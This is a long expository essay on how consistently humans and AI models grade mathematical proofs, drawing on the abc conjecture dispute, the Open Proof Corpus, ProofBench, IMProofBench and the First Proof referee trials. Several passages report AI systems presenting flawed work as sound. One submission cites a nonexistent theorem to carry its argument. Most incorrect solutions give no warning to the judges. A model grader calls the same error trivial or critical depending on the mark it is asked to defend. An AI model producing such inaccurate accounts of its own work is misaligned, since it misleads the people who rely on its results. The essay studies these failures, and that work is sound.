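Experts are less reliable when they describe how they judge proofs. Mathematicians have reported that they skim the main steps of a proof to grasp its outline, as well as reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock did not see the mathematicians they studied skim in this way. Developers who ask experts to write grading instructions from their own habits may therefore get a procedure that the experts do not follow.

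### Marks, rankings and cut-offs

A mark out of ten reveals more about a grader's standards than a verdict of valid or invalid, because the grader has to decide how many points to deduct for each flaw. In *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs* (2016), four professors scored the same six student proofs out of ten and explained what they value in a well-written proof. Davies (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof*, likewise used mathematicians' grades for six undergraduate-level arguments to study what they believe about proof. Each study used only six arguments, and the first had only four graders, so they are better for learning why graders gave a mark than for estimating how much marks vary in general.

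Two graders can disagree about marks or verdicts even if they agree about which proofs are better. Suppose both rank ten proofs in the same order, but one accepts the best seven and the other only the best four. They give the same verdict on seven of the ten proofs, and Cohen's kappa is 0.44, which looks mediocre. If they had compared the proofs in pairs, they would have agreed on all 45 pairs.

*Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports an extremely high level of agreement among 38 mathematicians who compared several proofs of the same proposition by how well they explained it. Explanatory value sounds more subjective than validity, but the mathematicians may have agreed so closely partly because they did not have to decide how explanatory a proof must be to count as an explanation. The study covered only one proposition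 and did not ask about validity, so it does not show that they would also have agreed on how to rank proofs by validity.

In the example with ten proofs, the lenient grader accepts all three disputed proofs and the strict one rejects them. This one-sided pattern suggests different thresholds, but it also appears when one grader misses more errors than the other. Researchers can distinguish the two causes by showing the lenient grader the flaw, as Inglis and colleagues did. If the grader is surprised and changes the verdict, the grader had overlooked the error.

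### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Showing people an objection does not always clarify what they disagree about. The best-known recent example concerns the abc conjecture, a statement about equations a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common prime factor.

The conjecture is about how c compares with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, much larger than 21. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are only 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, which is smaller than 32. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* reports that the product is smaller than c in only seven of the 3,044 equations in which a and b are at most 100. According to the conjecture, if we raise the product to any fixed power greater than 1, only finitely many equations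 have a c larger than the result. In the second example, 32 is larger than 30 but smaller than 30 to the power 1.02, which is about 32.1.

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. They ran to more than 500 pages, relied on roughly 500 pages of his earlier work and used a largely unfamiliar vocabulary. Many readers gave up. Several of those who persisted got stuck at the proof of Corollary 3.12, and three of them, without coordinating, wrote to Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, to say so. They could still all have misunderstood the proof in the same way, which is more or less what Mochizuki believes.

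In a simplified version of the argument, each equation corresponds to a geometric object called an elliptic curve, which has a size called its height. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), the essential claim is that the height h equals N times itself, up to a small error, for some large number N. If Nh is at most h + e, where e is the error, then h is at most e / (N − 1). The height is therefore bounded, and a bound of this kind leads to the conjecture.

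To make the comparison, Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and links them by raising numbers to the power N. This link preserves multiplication but not addition. With N = 2, for example, (3 × 5)² equals 3² × 5², but (3 + 5)² is 64 while 3² + 5² is 34. Mochizuki therefore insists on keeping the copies separate and using only the structure they share.

Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, who won a Fields Medal later that year, and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt, an expert in Mochizuki's area, spent a week discussing the proof with him in March 2018. They concluded that it has a gap that nobody can repair. The proof compares two sizes measured in different copies of the real numbers, and Scholze and Stix argue that the units of measurement do not match. If we follow the links from copy to copy around a circle, the unit depends on which way we go. They say that the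 argument as it stands compares the wrong quantities, and that adjusting the units to match makes the inequality meaningless. In the simplified version, using a unit N times as long on the left turns Nh into h. The inequality then becomes h ≤ h + e, which is true for every height and so puts no limit on h.

Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating certain objects as identical when he had deliberately kept them distinct. The essay in Inference explains why this point is hard to settle. Mathematicians in Scholze and Stix's field can often treat two objects with the same structure as the same object, which makes their work much easier. This is a mistake if the objects match only after someone has ignored part of their structure. Scholze and Stix acknowledged that their simplifications might have removed something essential. According to the essay, they might be wrong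 about the flaw, and the proof might still have a gap elsewhere.

The two sides disagree about what the disputed step means, as well as about how much justification a proof needs. Scholze wrote in 2017 that he could not follow the logic of Mochizuki's proof beyond a certain figure, and complained that its supporters would not admit that it needed more explanation. Mochizuki suggested that his critics had not spent enough time on unfamiliar ideas. Scholze therefore attributed the disagreement to a missing argument, while Mochizuki attributed it to missing background knowledge. A grader restricted to "correct" and "incorrect" could not accurately record Scholze's 2017 position.

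O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, took the social view of proof and placed the burden on Mochizuki. She wrote that an argument becomes a proof only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to decipher it. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to rely on, but a correct argument can fail it. Kurt Heegner published a solution to a famous problem in number theory in 1952. Other mathematicians thought his obscurely written argument was fatally flawed, but it turned out to be right.

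Counting supporters does not help much either. In 2018 Ivan Fesenko, a mathematician at the University of Nottingham, said that between 12 and 18 people who had studied the proof in depth believed it. Conrad objected that only people close to Mochizuki had vouched for it. People who find an argument unconvincing tend to stop reading, so believers are probably overrepresented among those who study it longest. But those who stopped early may have missed what would have convinced them.

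The disagreement has continued since the papers were published. Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published* reported in 2020 that a journal had accepted them. Mochizuki is the journal's chief editor, and his institute publishes it. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, repeated his argument that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete but that Joshi's own series of papers supplies a sound version of the theory. James Douglas Boyd, who had interviewed Mochizuki and his colleagues, wrote another report in 2025. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, quoted in *The ABC Conjecture Has Probably Not Been Proven* (2025), said that Boyd's report explains why Scholze and Stix's objection is a significant problem for the proof. Mochizuki denounced the report. In October 2025 he was still answering critics on "issues of identification",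 the point that had divided the two sides in Kyoto, in his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*. By April 2026 his group had outlined the last part of the disputed step in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, but considered the outline too bare to release.

In early December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture with the company's model Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported that he released the statements of the results in Lean first, with the proofs to follow. A proof by another route would show that the conjecture is true but not whether Mochizuki's argument is valid, so the original dispute could continue.

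### Do mathematicians reliably agree?

Disputes like this one are unusual in mathematics. The philosopher Jody Azzouni has called the high degree of consensus among mathematicians the "benign fixation" of the field. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (Pelc, 2014) quotes his explanation, which is that an ordinary proof indicates a derivation, a complete chain of formal steps that a machine could check. Azzouni argues that mathematicians agree so readily because this derivation exists, even though they almost never write it out.

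Yehuda Rav, another philosopher, objected that mathematicians accept proofs because they understand what the terms mean, and that formal rules cannot capture this understanding. Pelc argued that for many theorems, nobody knew whether a derivation short enough to carry out existed, so the idea of one could not make anybody more confident in the theorem. He accepted that a derivation would increase confidence if someone could produce and check it. Mathematicians can now do this for some very difficult results. Raw Story reports that the teams behind Lean certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after he unveiled it.

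This weakens Pelc's objection, but Azzouni's explanation also doesn't account for the disagreement between the two graders of the student's integral. Both graders could be certain that a full derivation exists, and both could write it out. That shared belief would lead them to agree on the theorem, but they would still give different marks because they disagree about how much of the derivation the student had to supply.

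De Toffoli and Fontanari defend a more limited form of consensus, in which mathematicians can disagree indefinitely about axioms, what numbers are or who deserves credit, but usually settle quickly whether a particular argument is a proof. For example, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 argument for the four-colour theorem. Eleven years later Percy Heawood pointed out configurations that Kempe had not considered, and nobody defended the argument after that. De Toffoli and Fontanari attribute this quick agreement to a norm that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls convertibility. Mathematicians expect a proof to contain enough detail that any counterexample to the theorem will show which step is wrong, so a vague doubt about the whole proof becomes a question about one step.

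Their main exception is a dispute that the Italian mathematicians Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi carried on in print from 1921 to 1949 over a series of attempts to prove a theorem about algebraic surfaces. Henri Poincaré had already proved the theorem in 1910 with methods from analysis, but Enriques and Severi were arguing about purely algebraic proofs, and nobody found one until 1960. Convertibility is less useful in such a case, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. A critic can still look for a counterexample to an intermediate claim, but only if the author has stated it precisely enough to test. The same difficulty would apply to Mochizuki's papers if the abc conjecture were known to be true.

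Aberdein (2022), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, goes further and suggests that the abc dispute may be a case of deep disagreement. The philosopher Robert Fogelin used this term for disputes that come from a clash of underlying principles and can leave even careful, unbiased people divided. In an influential account, Michael Lynch counts a disagreement as deep only if the two sides accept no further principle that could settle it. For Aberdein, it is enough that one side's key concepts have no equivalent on the other side.

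The abc dispute does not clearly meet Lynch's condition for a deep disagreement. Mochizuki describes the logic of the disputed part as simple and proposes to write it in a form that a computer can check. If his critics accept that test, the two sides share a way to settle the dispute, and it would not be deep even if carrying out the test takes years.

It is uncertain how rare such cases are. Historians write about the disputes that became notorious, and the surveys used only a few arguments, some of them unusual, so neither source gives a rate. Even if long disputes are very rare, labels may still conflict. The consensus that impressed Azzouni forms after other mathematicians have read, questioned and corrected a proof, and it can be wrong at first, as it was with Kempe. A label usually records one person's first verdict on a text that nobody has revised. The judges of the *Open Proof Corpus*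 gave conflicting verdicts on a tenth of the proofs that were graded twice, and mathematicians could do the same even if they eventually agreed on almost every theorem. The abc dispute refutes only the strongest claim, that competent mathematicians always come to agree. The calculus study should worry anyone collecting labels more, because most of those who accepted the argument still accepted it after reading the case against it.

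## Overlooked errors in the grading of competition proofs

Graders of competition proofs have advantages that most other graders lack. The problems have known solutions, someone can write down in advance what a proof must contain, and former contestants know the conventions. If these graders still disagree, different standards are probably not the only reason.

The *Open Proof Corpus* contains 5,062 AI-written proofs for 1,010 problems, about 84 percent of them at high-school level. Two judges gave different verdicts 9.6 percent of the time, even though the organisers had worked hard to make the judges apply one standard.

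### One standard for thirteen judges

Dekoninck and colleagues told the judges to accept any proof that would earn at least five of the seven points in a competition. An acceptable proof could contain a small, easily fixed calculation error or miss an easy special case. The judges were to reject a proof that called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, or extended a pattern from a few examples without proving it. A proof could cite only theorems that the judge could find immediately online.

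Rules like these settle many questions that divided the mathematicians in the calculus study. The organisers tested the rules in a pilot phase. Four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, and roughly 35 percent of these went to two judges. The organisers encouraged the judges to ask about even small ambiguities and revised the instructions after getting their feedback.

During the main phase, the coordinator reviewed conflicting verdicts to find out whether a judge had misunderstood the task, the instructions were ambiguous, or a judge had missed an error. Most came from missed errors. Clearer instructions could not have prevented these, because a rule about which errors are serious does not help a judge who has not noticed the error.

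This diagnosis depends on how one person read the judges' written justifications. A judge who rejects a proof normally names the flaw, but a judge who accepts it may not mention a flaw they noticed but considered harmless. The coordinator could therefore have mistaken some differences in standards for oversights. Showing the flaw to the judge who had accepted the proof, as Inglis and colleagues did, would distinguish between them. Still, the teaching assistants in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* also often disagreed because of oversights, so the pattern is not limited to this corpus.

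### How a careful reader misses a gap

Suppose a problem asks for a proof that all positive numbers a, b and c satisfy

a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ 3abc

and a model submits this argument:

> Without loss of generality, let a ≥ b ≥ c. Write S for the left side and let T = ab² + bc² + ca². Then S − T = (a − b)(b − c)(a − c) ≥ 0, so S ≥ T. Also, S + T − 6abc = a(b − c)² + b(c − a)² + c(a − b)² ≥ 0, so S + T ≥ 6abc. Therefore 2S ≥ S + T ≥ 6abc, and S ≥ 3abc.

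The inequality is true and both identities are correct, but the first sentence contains a mistake. We can choose the order of the letters freely only if swapping them leaves the problem unchanged. Replacing a by b, b by c and c by a leaves S unchanged, so we may assume that a is the largest. But swapping b and c turns S into T, so we can't also assume that b ≥ c. If a = 3, b = 1 and c = 2, then S is 23 and T is 25, so the step S ≥ T fails. The argument covers only half of the possible orders.

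A grader could check the algebra twice and still accept this proof, because its first sentence contains nothing to calculate and many correct proofs of inequalities begin with the same phrase. The official solution might not help either. It would probably apply the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means to the three terms on the left, which takes one line and never puts the variables in order. If a second grader happens to try 3, 1 and 2, the two will give opposite verdicts even though they apply the same standard. The first grader would probably switch after hearing those numbers.

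The real errors in the corpus can be just as small. In one proof by DeepSeek's model R1, the only visible sign of the mistake is an inequality symbol that points the wrong way. R1 knew that a quantity was at least 3 − s/3 and correctly showed that s was at least 3. It concluded that the quantity was at least 2. But 3 − s/3 gets smaller as s grows, so it is at most 2, and the conclusion does not follow.

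Incorrect solutions also rarely came with a warning to the judges. Among more than 1,700 of them, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 in which the model stated that it could not solve the problem, and OpenAI's o3 wrote 109 of those.

### Uncertain verdicts and AI-written summaries

Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise for a proof or found it too convoluted, and they could flag a verdict as uncertain. They flagged fewer than 3 percent of the proofs, while pairs of judges disagreed on 9.6 percent of those graded twice. If the proofs graded twice were typical, at least two thirds of the disagreements involved no flag. This fits the coordinator's diagnosis, because a judge who has missed an error has no particular reason to feel unsure. Flags are more useful for borderline proofs whose flaws the judge has seen. Abstentions probably raised the agreement rate somewhat by removing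 confusing proofs.

The organisers introduced a more direct remedy after several hundred proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a short summary of each proof and listed up to four possible problems, such as a missing case or a skipped calculation. The organisers told it to include doubtful points and leave the verdict to the judge. The judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors.

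To check for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the human verdicts matched o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change. They found no significant difference, which suggests that the judges were not simply adopting the model's opinion. The check is less informative about errors that the model missed. If two judges rely on the same list, they may both overlook an error that is not on it, which would raise the agreement rate without making the verdicts more accurate.

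### Marks out of seven

Numerical marks show how far graders disagree, which verdicts of correct or incorrect cannot. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and the experts considered about 85 percent of the schemes reasonable. They treated the schemes as guides, so a valid proof by another route could still earn full marks.

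Two experts first marked 108 proofs and discussed their differences to settle a common protocol. More than one expert marked 41 percent of the full set, or about 180 proofs. Their marks were within one point of each other for 87.5 percent of these proofs. The team flagged the roughly 22 proofs with larger gaps, and the experts discussed them until they agreed. The experts worked in the same rooms and could consult an AI-generated judgement of each proof, so their first marks may not have been fully independent.

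In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The resulting 48 solutions were then marked independently by two experts, who both had the official solution and marking scheme.

| | Open Proof Corpus | ProofBench | Ospanov and colleagues |
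|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs graded twice | About 500 | About 180 | 48 |
| Scale | Correct or incorrect | 0 to 7 | 0 to 7 |
| Same verdict or mark | 90.4% | Not reported | 58% |
| Within one point | Does not apply | 87.5% | 85% |
| Within two points | Does not apply | Not reported | 94% |

The two experts in the last column gave the same mark to about 28 solutions. Their marks differed by one point on 13 solutions, by two points on four, and by more on three. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises the square of the gap between two marks, was 0.76.

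The experts then discussed their disagreements and settled on one mark for each solution. The agreement rate after discussion would necessarily be 100 percent, both here and for the flagged proofs in ProofBench, so it would not show whether the marks had become more accurate. To check that, other experts would have to mark the same proofs without seeing the agreed marks. Discussion can correct an overlooked error, because one expert can point it out to the other, but it can also produce a compromise between two defensible marks.

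### Why partial credit divides graders

Ma and colleagues sort marks into four bands: 0 for an incorrect proof, 1 to 3 for partial progress, 4 to 6 for a nearly complete proof and 7 for a fully correct one. Their experts had to agree on the band, but not on the exact mark within it. Some initial variation in marks from 1 to 6 was expected, because the graders were using judgement even with a marking scheme.

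The highest and lowest marks are simpler to assign. A proof gets 7 if nothing of substance is missing and 0 if nothing in it deserves credit. For any other mark, a grader has to decide how much an incomplete argument is worth, which can be difficult. For example, one ProofBench marking scheme awards five points for the earlier steps of a proof and two for a final lemma, or one if the proof of the lemma is partial, but limits the total to five if the lemma is flawed. Two graders may find the same hole in the lemma's proof, but the one who calls the proof "partial" gives 6 and the one who calls the lemma "flawed" gives 5.

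An early mistake also raises the question of whether later steps that depend on it should earn any credit. One solution in the study by Ospanov and colleagues sets up the wrong graph and then applies a standard theorem to it. The experts gave the solution 0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took a point off for the graph but gave full credit for the later steps, and the average mark it gave over 16 attempts was 5.25.

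In another solution, an index is off by one. The experts gave the solution 5. Gemini 3 Pro gave it 7 every time, and in one attempt it identified the error but dismissed it as a copying slip. When the researchers asked the same model to defend a mark of 5, it called the slip a critical error that left a significant gap in the proof. Both descriptions are plausible. This is a threshold difference, so drawing more attention to the index would not resolve it.

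Ospanov and colleagues also had two experts mark 50 solutions in which a language model had planted the errors. The experts gave the same mark only 51 percent of the time but were never more than one point apart. One-point differences probably arise because it is hard to decide how many points to deduct for a flaw, while a gap of three or more points suggests that one grader missed something or that they disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Small differences can still matter. The *Open Proof Corpus* set the boundary between its two verdicts at five points, so judges who would have given 4 and 5 had to give opposite verdicts.

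Model graders provide some indirect evidence that a worthless proof is easier to mark than one that nearly works. ProofGrader, which Ma and colleagues built from five runs of o3, came within one point of the experts' marks on about 78 percent of ProofBench. It did so on 93 percent of proofs by two weaker models, about 70 percent of which had earned 0.

Marking schemes seem to help graders mainly by showing how many points each step is worth. With neither a marking scheme nor the official solution, o3's grades differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average. The official solution reduced the gap to 1.33, while the marking scheme alone reduced it to 1.07. For the simpler verdicts in the *Open Proof Corpus*, the official solution made almost no difference to GPT-5, which matched 89.3 percent of the labels without it and 89.0 percent with it.

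### Is a model judge "on-par" with a human?

Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5 judged proofs with 90.8 percent accuracy, which they call "on-par" with human performance. That figure compares the majority vote of five runs with human verdicts on 292 proofs. Most of those proofs presumably had only one human judge, since only about a tenth of the corpus had two. The human baseline of 90.4 percent is the rate at which two judges agreed, measured on a largely different set of proofs.

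GPT-5 agreed with a human judge about as often as a second judge did, but the samples are small enough that the true rates could differ by about four points in either direction. The comparison also used five votes by the model but only one by a person.

GPT-5's actual error rate is harder to determine. Suppose that about 5 percent of the labels are wrong, as the assumption of independent errors implies. GPT-5 disagreed with 9.2 percent of the labels. If it rejected every wrong label, it made mistakes on only about 4 percent of the proofs. If it repeated every wrong label, it made mistakes on about 14 percent, because those errors add to the 9.2 percent. If its errors were independent of those in the labels, the figure would be 4.6 percent, slightly better than a human judge. Shared errors are plausible because many of the judges had worked from lists written by another OpenAI model.

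If human judges disagree mostly because some of them overlook errors, most of the wrong labels belong to flawed proofs that a judge accepted. A model that finds the error in such a proof is marked wrong. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) concludes that label noise makes this test set unsuitable for evaluating strong model judges. It also measures how often the proofs that a model judge accepts have the correct final answer, which does not depend on human verdicts. This check can't detect a flawed proof of a correct answer, but a model can't pass it by copying human oversights.

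Correcting labels can even change which judge scores higher. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives an example from outside mathematics, using 240 answers from a benchmark for detecting made-up statements. A judging system called JEV matched 87.5 percent of the original labels, and OpenAI's GPT-6 matched 86.7 percent. After the research team replaced 28 labels, GPT-6 matched 98.3 percent and JEV 95.8 percent. The relabeling was neither independent nor a random audit, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the original labels were too noisy to rank two judges that were so close.

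Asking a stronger model to settle the conflicts does not avoid the problem. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-5.5 regraded 25 proofs that three model judges had all passed and a human had failed, and it agreed with the human on 15 and the models on 10. Some disputes were about questions such as whether an Olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Neither the human labels nor the models' grades were therefore simply wrong where they conflicted.

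The models look weaker when they are compared with a mark agreed by two experts. The models that Ospanov and colleagues tested stayed below a weighted kappa of 0.70 with the agreed marks, even when given the official solution and marking scheme. Without that material, none exceeded 0.53. The two experts' own marks had a kappa of 0.76 with each other before discussion. Each expert then helped to set the agreed mark, so each would probably match it more closely than that, and the models' shortfall is probably larger than the gap between these figures. Gemini 3 Pro graded each solution 16 times and gave the same mark every time on 38 of the 48 solutions. Taking its most common mark for each solution raised its kappa only from 0.449 to 0.454.

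Models and people also tend to make different mistakes. Ma and colleagues compared the marks o3 gave with and without the official solution and marking scheme, and examined the 20 proofs on which the marks differed most. Sixteen were presented in a sophisticated way but contained a fundamental logical error. Without the solution and scheme, o3 called one proof for a problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, essentially correct and gave it 7. With them, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1.

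Other model graders are too strict. In the study of teaching assistants, two groups of human graders agreed on 93 percent of their marks for a late part of a problem, but each group agreed with the model on only a third. The model took points off for skipping steps that the course allowed students to skip. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions. The grader showed signs of catching details that people overlook, but it occasionally missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct solutions that used an unusual approach. The paper recommends using it alongside human graders, which makes sense if the two miss different things.

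An agreement rate of 90.8 percent supports using GPT-5 as a second reader of high-school competition proofs, because it will disagree with the first reader about as often as another former contestant would. The rate doesn't show who is right when they disagree, and it may not hold for harder problems. On 560 solutions to Putnam problems, GPT-5's majority vote matched only 84.0 percent of the human labels. Without an agreement rate for human judges on those problems, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the model and how much from the labels.

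## Referees of research-level proofs

Thousands of people could competently grade an Olympiad proof, but perhaps only a few dozen could grade a proof at the frontier of research, and the best qualified of them is often the person who posed the problem. Grading a research proof also requires more knowledge of the literature. The judges of the *Open Proof Corpus* only had to accept citations that they could find immediately online, but a research proof may rest on a paper that few people have read, and its grader has to know whether the cited result exists and applies.

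Suppose a proof uses the fact that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers among the positive whole numbers, and cites Mihăilescu's theorem. A grader who remembers this statement as Catalan's conjecture, which stayed open from 1844 until 2002, may fail the proof for assuming something unproved. Another grader may recognise the theorem and pass a proof that misuses it, for example by applying it to fractions, which it does not cover. The numbers 25/16 and 9/16 are both squares of fractions, and they differ by 1.

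### When a grader does not know the cited result

To test the grading in *IMProofBench*, Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians independently grade model answers to 18 of its questions, which gave 144 paired judgements. The two graders gave the same mark for progress, from 0 to 3, in 81 pairs (56.2 percent). They were one point apart in 48 pairs and further apart in 15. Cohen's kappa was 0.40, which implies that about 27 percent agreement would be expected by chance.

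The two experts who marked Olympiad solutions for Ospanov and colleagues gave the same mark 58 percent of the time, about as often as the *IMProofBench* graders did. Agreement should have been easier for the *IMProofBench* graders, who had only four marks to choose from instead of eight.

The 144 pairs also contain less information than 144 separate proofs would. Each question had eight pairs on average, so one misunderstanding about a question could affect several pairs. Overall agreement was at least 80 percent on nine of the questions, between 60 and 79 percent on eight, and below 60 percent on one.

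Graders also ticked boxes to describe each answer:

| What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% |
| Understanding of the problem | 81.5% |
| Useful progress | 75.9% |
| Invented facts | 74.4% |
| Misunderstood concept | 74.0% |
| Mistake in calculation | 70.4% |
| Creative insight | 68.9% |
| Faulty logic | 66.7% |

These rates exclude every pair in which a grader answered "not sure" or "not applicable", which probably raises them. The rate for faulty logic may be close to chance. If each grader reported faulty logic in 40 percent of answers, they would agree 52 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.31.

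Some of these disagreements may be about how to classify an error. The grading page lets graders record their own conventions, and gives the example of counting errors with matrices as calculation errors and errors of theory as logic errors. Two graders with different conventions could find the same mistake and tick different boxes. That would help explain why the graders agreed so poorly about calculation errors, which should be the easiest kind to confirm.

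Schmitt and colleagues found that some of the progress marks differed because the second grader did not know that a cited result existed and applied. They give no count, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement this explains.

Two graders may disagree about a proof because only one of them knows a theorem it uses. The grader who doesn't know the theorem is the stricter of the two, whereas a grader who overlooks an error is the more lenient. The stricter grader will probably change the verdict after seeing the paper that proves the theorem.

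Each question's author gave the benchmark's official marks. Schmitt and colleagues expect authors to have this problem much less often, because they know the literature around their own questions better than the second graders did. This is reasonable, so the official marks are probably more accurate than the 56.2 percent agreement rate suggests. But authors don't know everything that a model might cite. One expert said, "I was not familiar with the correct solution from the models", and added that it was relatively fundamental. Authors also describe 23 of the 77 questions as open research questions, and for some of these they have no solution to compare with the model's.

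### From a message board to thirty referees

First Proof began in February 2026 as an informal experiment in which its organisers published ten problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that OpenAI, academic researchers and amateurs had a week to try them with AI. Nobody formally graded the results, but mathematicians discussed them on a message board. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers soon found that some solutions were nearly impossible to check. In some cases they also could not tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

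Readers of a message board can catch a visible flaw in a short argument. But nobody is assigned to read a long, obscure argument to the end, so its correctness can stay unsettled even if many qualified people have glanced at it.

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. Four systems attempted ten new problems and produced 39 submissions, as one system returned nothing for one problem. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that the contributors of the problems suggested referees, and that the organisers needed several rounds of invitations to confirm thirty, three for each problem. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The editors gave the submissions animal names to hide which system had written them, and assigned two or three referees to each, depending on how intricate it looked.

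In a small field, anonymous referees can still be identifiable. One problem adapted a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently proved. A submission followed his argument closely and cited two older papers but not his. One referee found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited, and the editors remark that the review reveals who wrote it.

The judgements were not fully independent either. Referees could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, but had to reach their own verdicts. The same people also read several solutions to the same problem, and one referee reused a paragraph about missing citations in the reviews of two similar submissions. The 39 submissions are therefore a smaller test of agreement than 39 unrelated proofs would be. The referees' reports also compare the submissions with the contributors' own solutions, which is help that a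 journal referee lacks.

### Would the referee need to see the fix?

Referees put each submission into one of four categories. "Essentially flawless" meant that any objections were about style. "Minor revisions" meant a few easily corrected errors, and "major revisions" meant a flaw that would take significant work to fix. "Reject" meant that the proof's strategy was not clearly salvageable. The first two categories counted as a pass.

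Some referees asked where the boundaries between ratings were. The editors told them to imagine that a mathematician who knows the field had corrected any error or gap in the submission. It needed minor revisions if the referee would be confident enough in the result not to review the correction, and major revisions otherwise. The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution had to be rated minor revisions or better, however bad its writing or citations.

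This is a good test because it replaces a vague question about how serious a gap is with a concrete prediction. The mathematicians who split over the calculus argument had no such test. But the verdict then depends on what the referee knows. A referee who immediately sees how to fill a gap will trust a colleague to fill it, while one who doesn't will want to check, so two referees could apply the test correctly and one could pass the proof while the other fails it.

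For example, a referee noted an unclear step in one of the Möbius submissions, and further analysis showed that the step follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. The submission passed, but a referee who had not realized this might have asked for a repair.

Experts in the same field can need very different amounts of time to solve the same problem. The two people who contributed a problem in computability theory took several days to solve it. One referee pointed out that an expert who knew certain other papers well enough could have solved it in a few hours.

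The grade "minor revisions" covers both mathematical errors and inadequate citations. A chart of every referee's grade, reproduced by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, marks the two separately. Two referees who both chose "minor revisions" may therefore have disagreed about whether the mathematics contained an error.

### How often the referees agreed

For each submission, the editors summarised the referee reports and made a single decision. According to their summaries, the referees made the same recommendation on 22 of the 39 submissions and different ones on two. For the other 15, the summaries give the decision and the main comments but not every referee's recommendation.

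| Editors' decision | Submissions | Unanimous | Split | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Minor revisions | 12 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Major revisions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject | 19 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 39 | 22 | 2 | 15 |

The referees were therefore unanimous on between 56 and 95 percent of submissions. The true figure is probably not near the top of that range, because an editor has more reason to mention that all three referees agreed than to describe a small difference.

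Referees mostly agreed on the clear failures. They unanimously rejected at least 12 of the 19 submissions that the editors rejected, and the summaries mention a split on only one. Many of these submissions had flaws that took little expertise to see. Five included an admission that they were incomplete, two were attempts to prove the opposite of the right answer, and two did not prove what the problem asked for. Nine of the 19 came from one system, Princeton's Momus, whose runs had suffered technical faults.

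High agreement on such submissions is weak evidence of how referees would handle better ones. As AI systems improve, referees will see fewer proofs that fail on the first page and more that nearly work, so they may well disagree more often. The Olympiad marks in ProofBench also suggest this, since a model grader's marks were closest to the experts' on weak proofs.

Other rejections required specialist knowledge. Submission 5C claimed to prove that a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. Its key step cited a result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning that there may be exceptions with total probability zero. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error, but all three referees recommended rejection.

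Submission 4C stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the result it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. That paper contains no such statement, and all three referees noticed. A grader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong, because the rest of the argument follows trivially from the invented theorem.

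Missing background knowledge can therefore lead graders to reject good proofs or accept bad ones. The second graders in *IMProofBench* rejected solutions because they did not know that a real theorem existed. A grader of 4C could have accepted a worthless proof by assuming that a nonexistent theorem was real. The second mistake is a serious risk when language models write the proofs. The First Proof referees repeatedly complained that submissions handled routine steps in meticulous detail but justified the hardest ones only by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result.

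### Submissions 1A, 8A and 10C

The two recorded disagreements between referees had little to do with whether a proof was correct. Both referees of submission 1A, a solution to the computability problem, thought it was correct. One asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other noticed that a summary of the strategy was "at best misleading" but rated the submission essentially flawless because the proof did not depend on the summary. The editors chose minor revisions.

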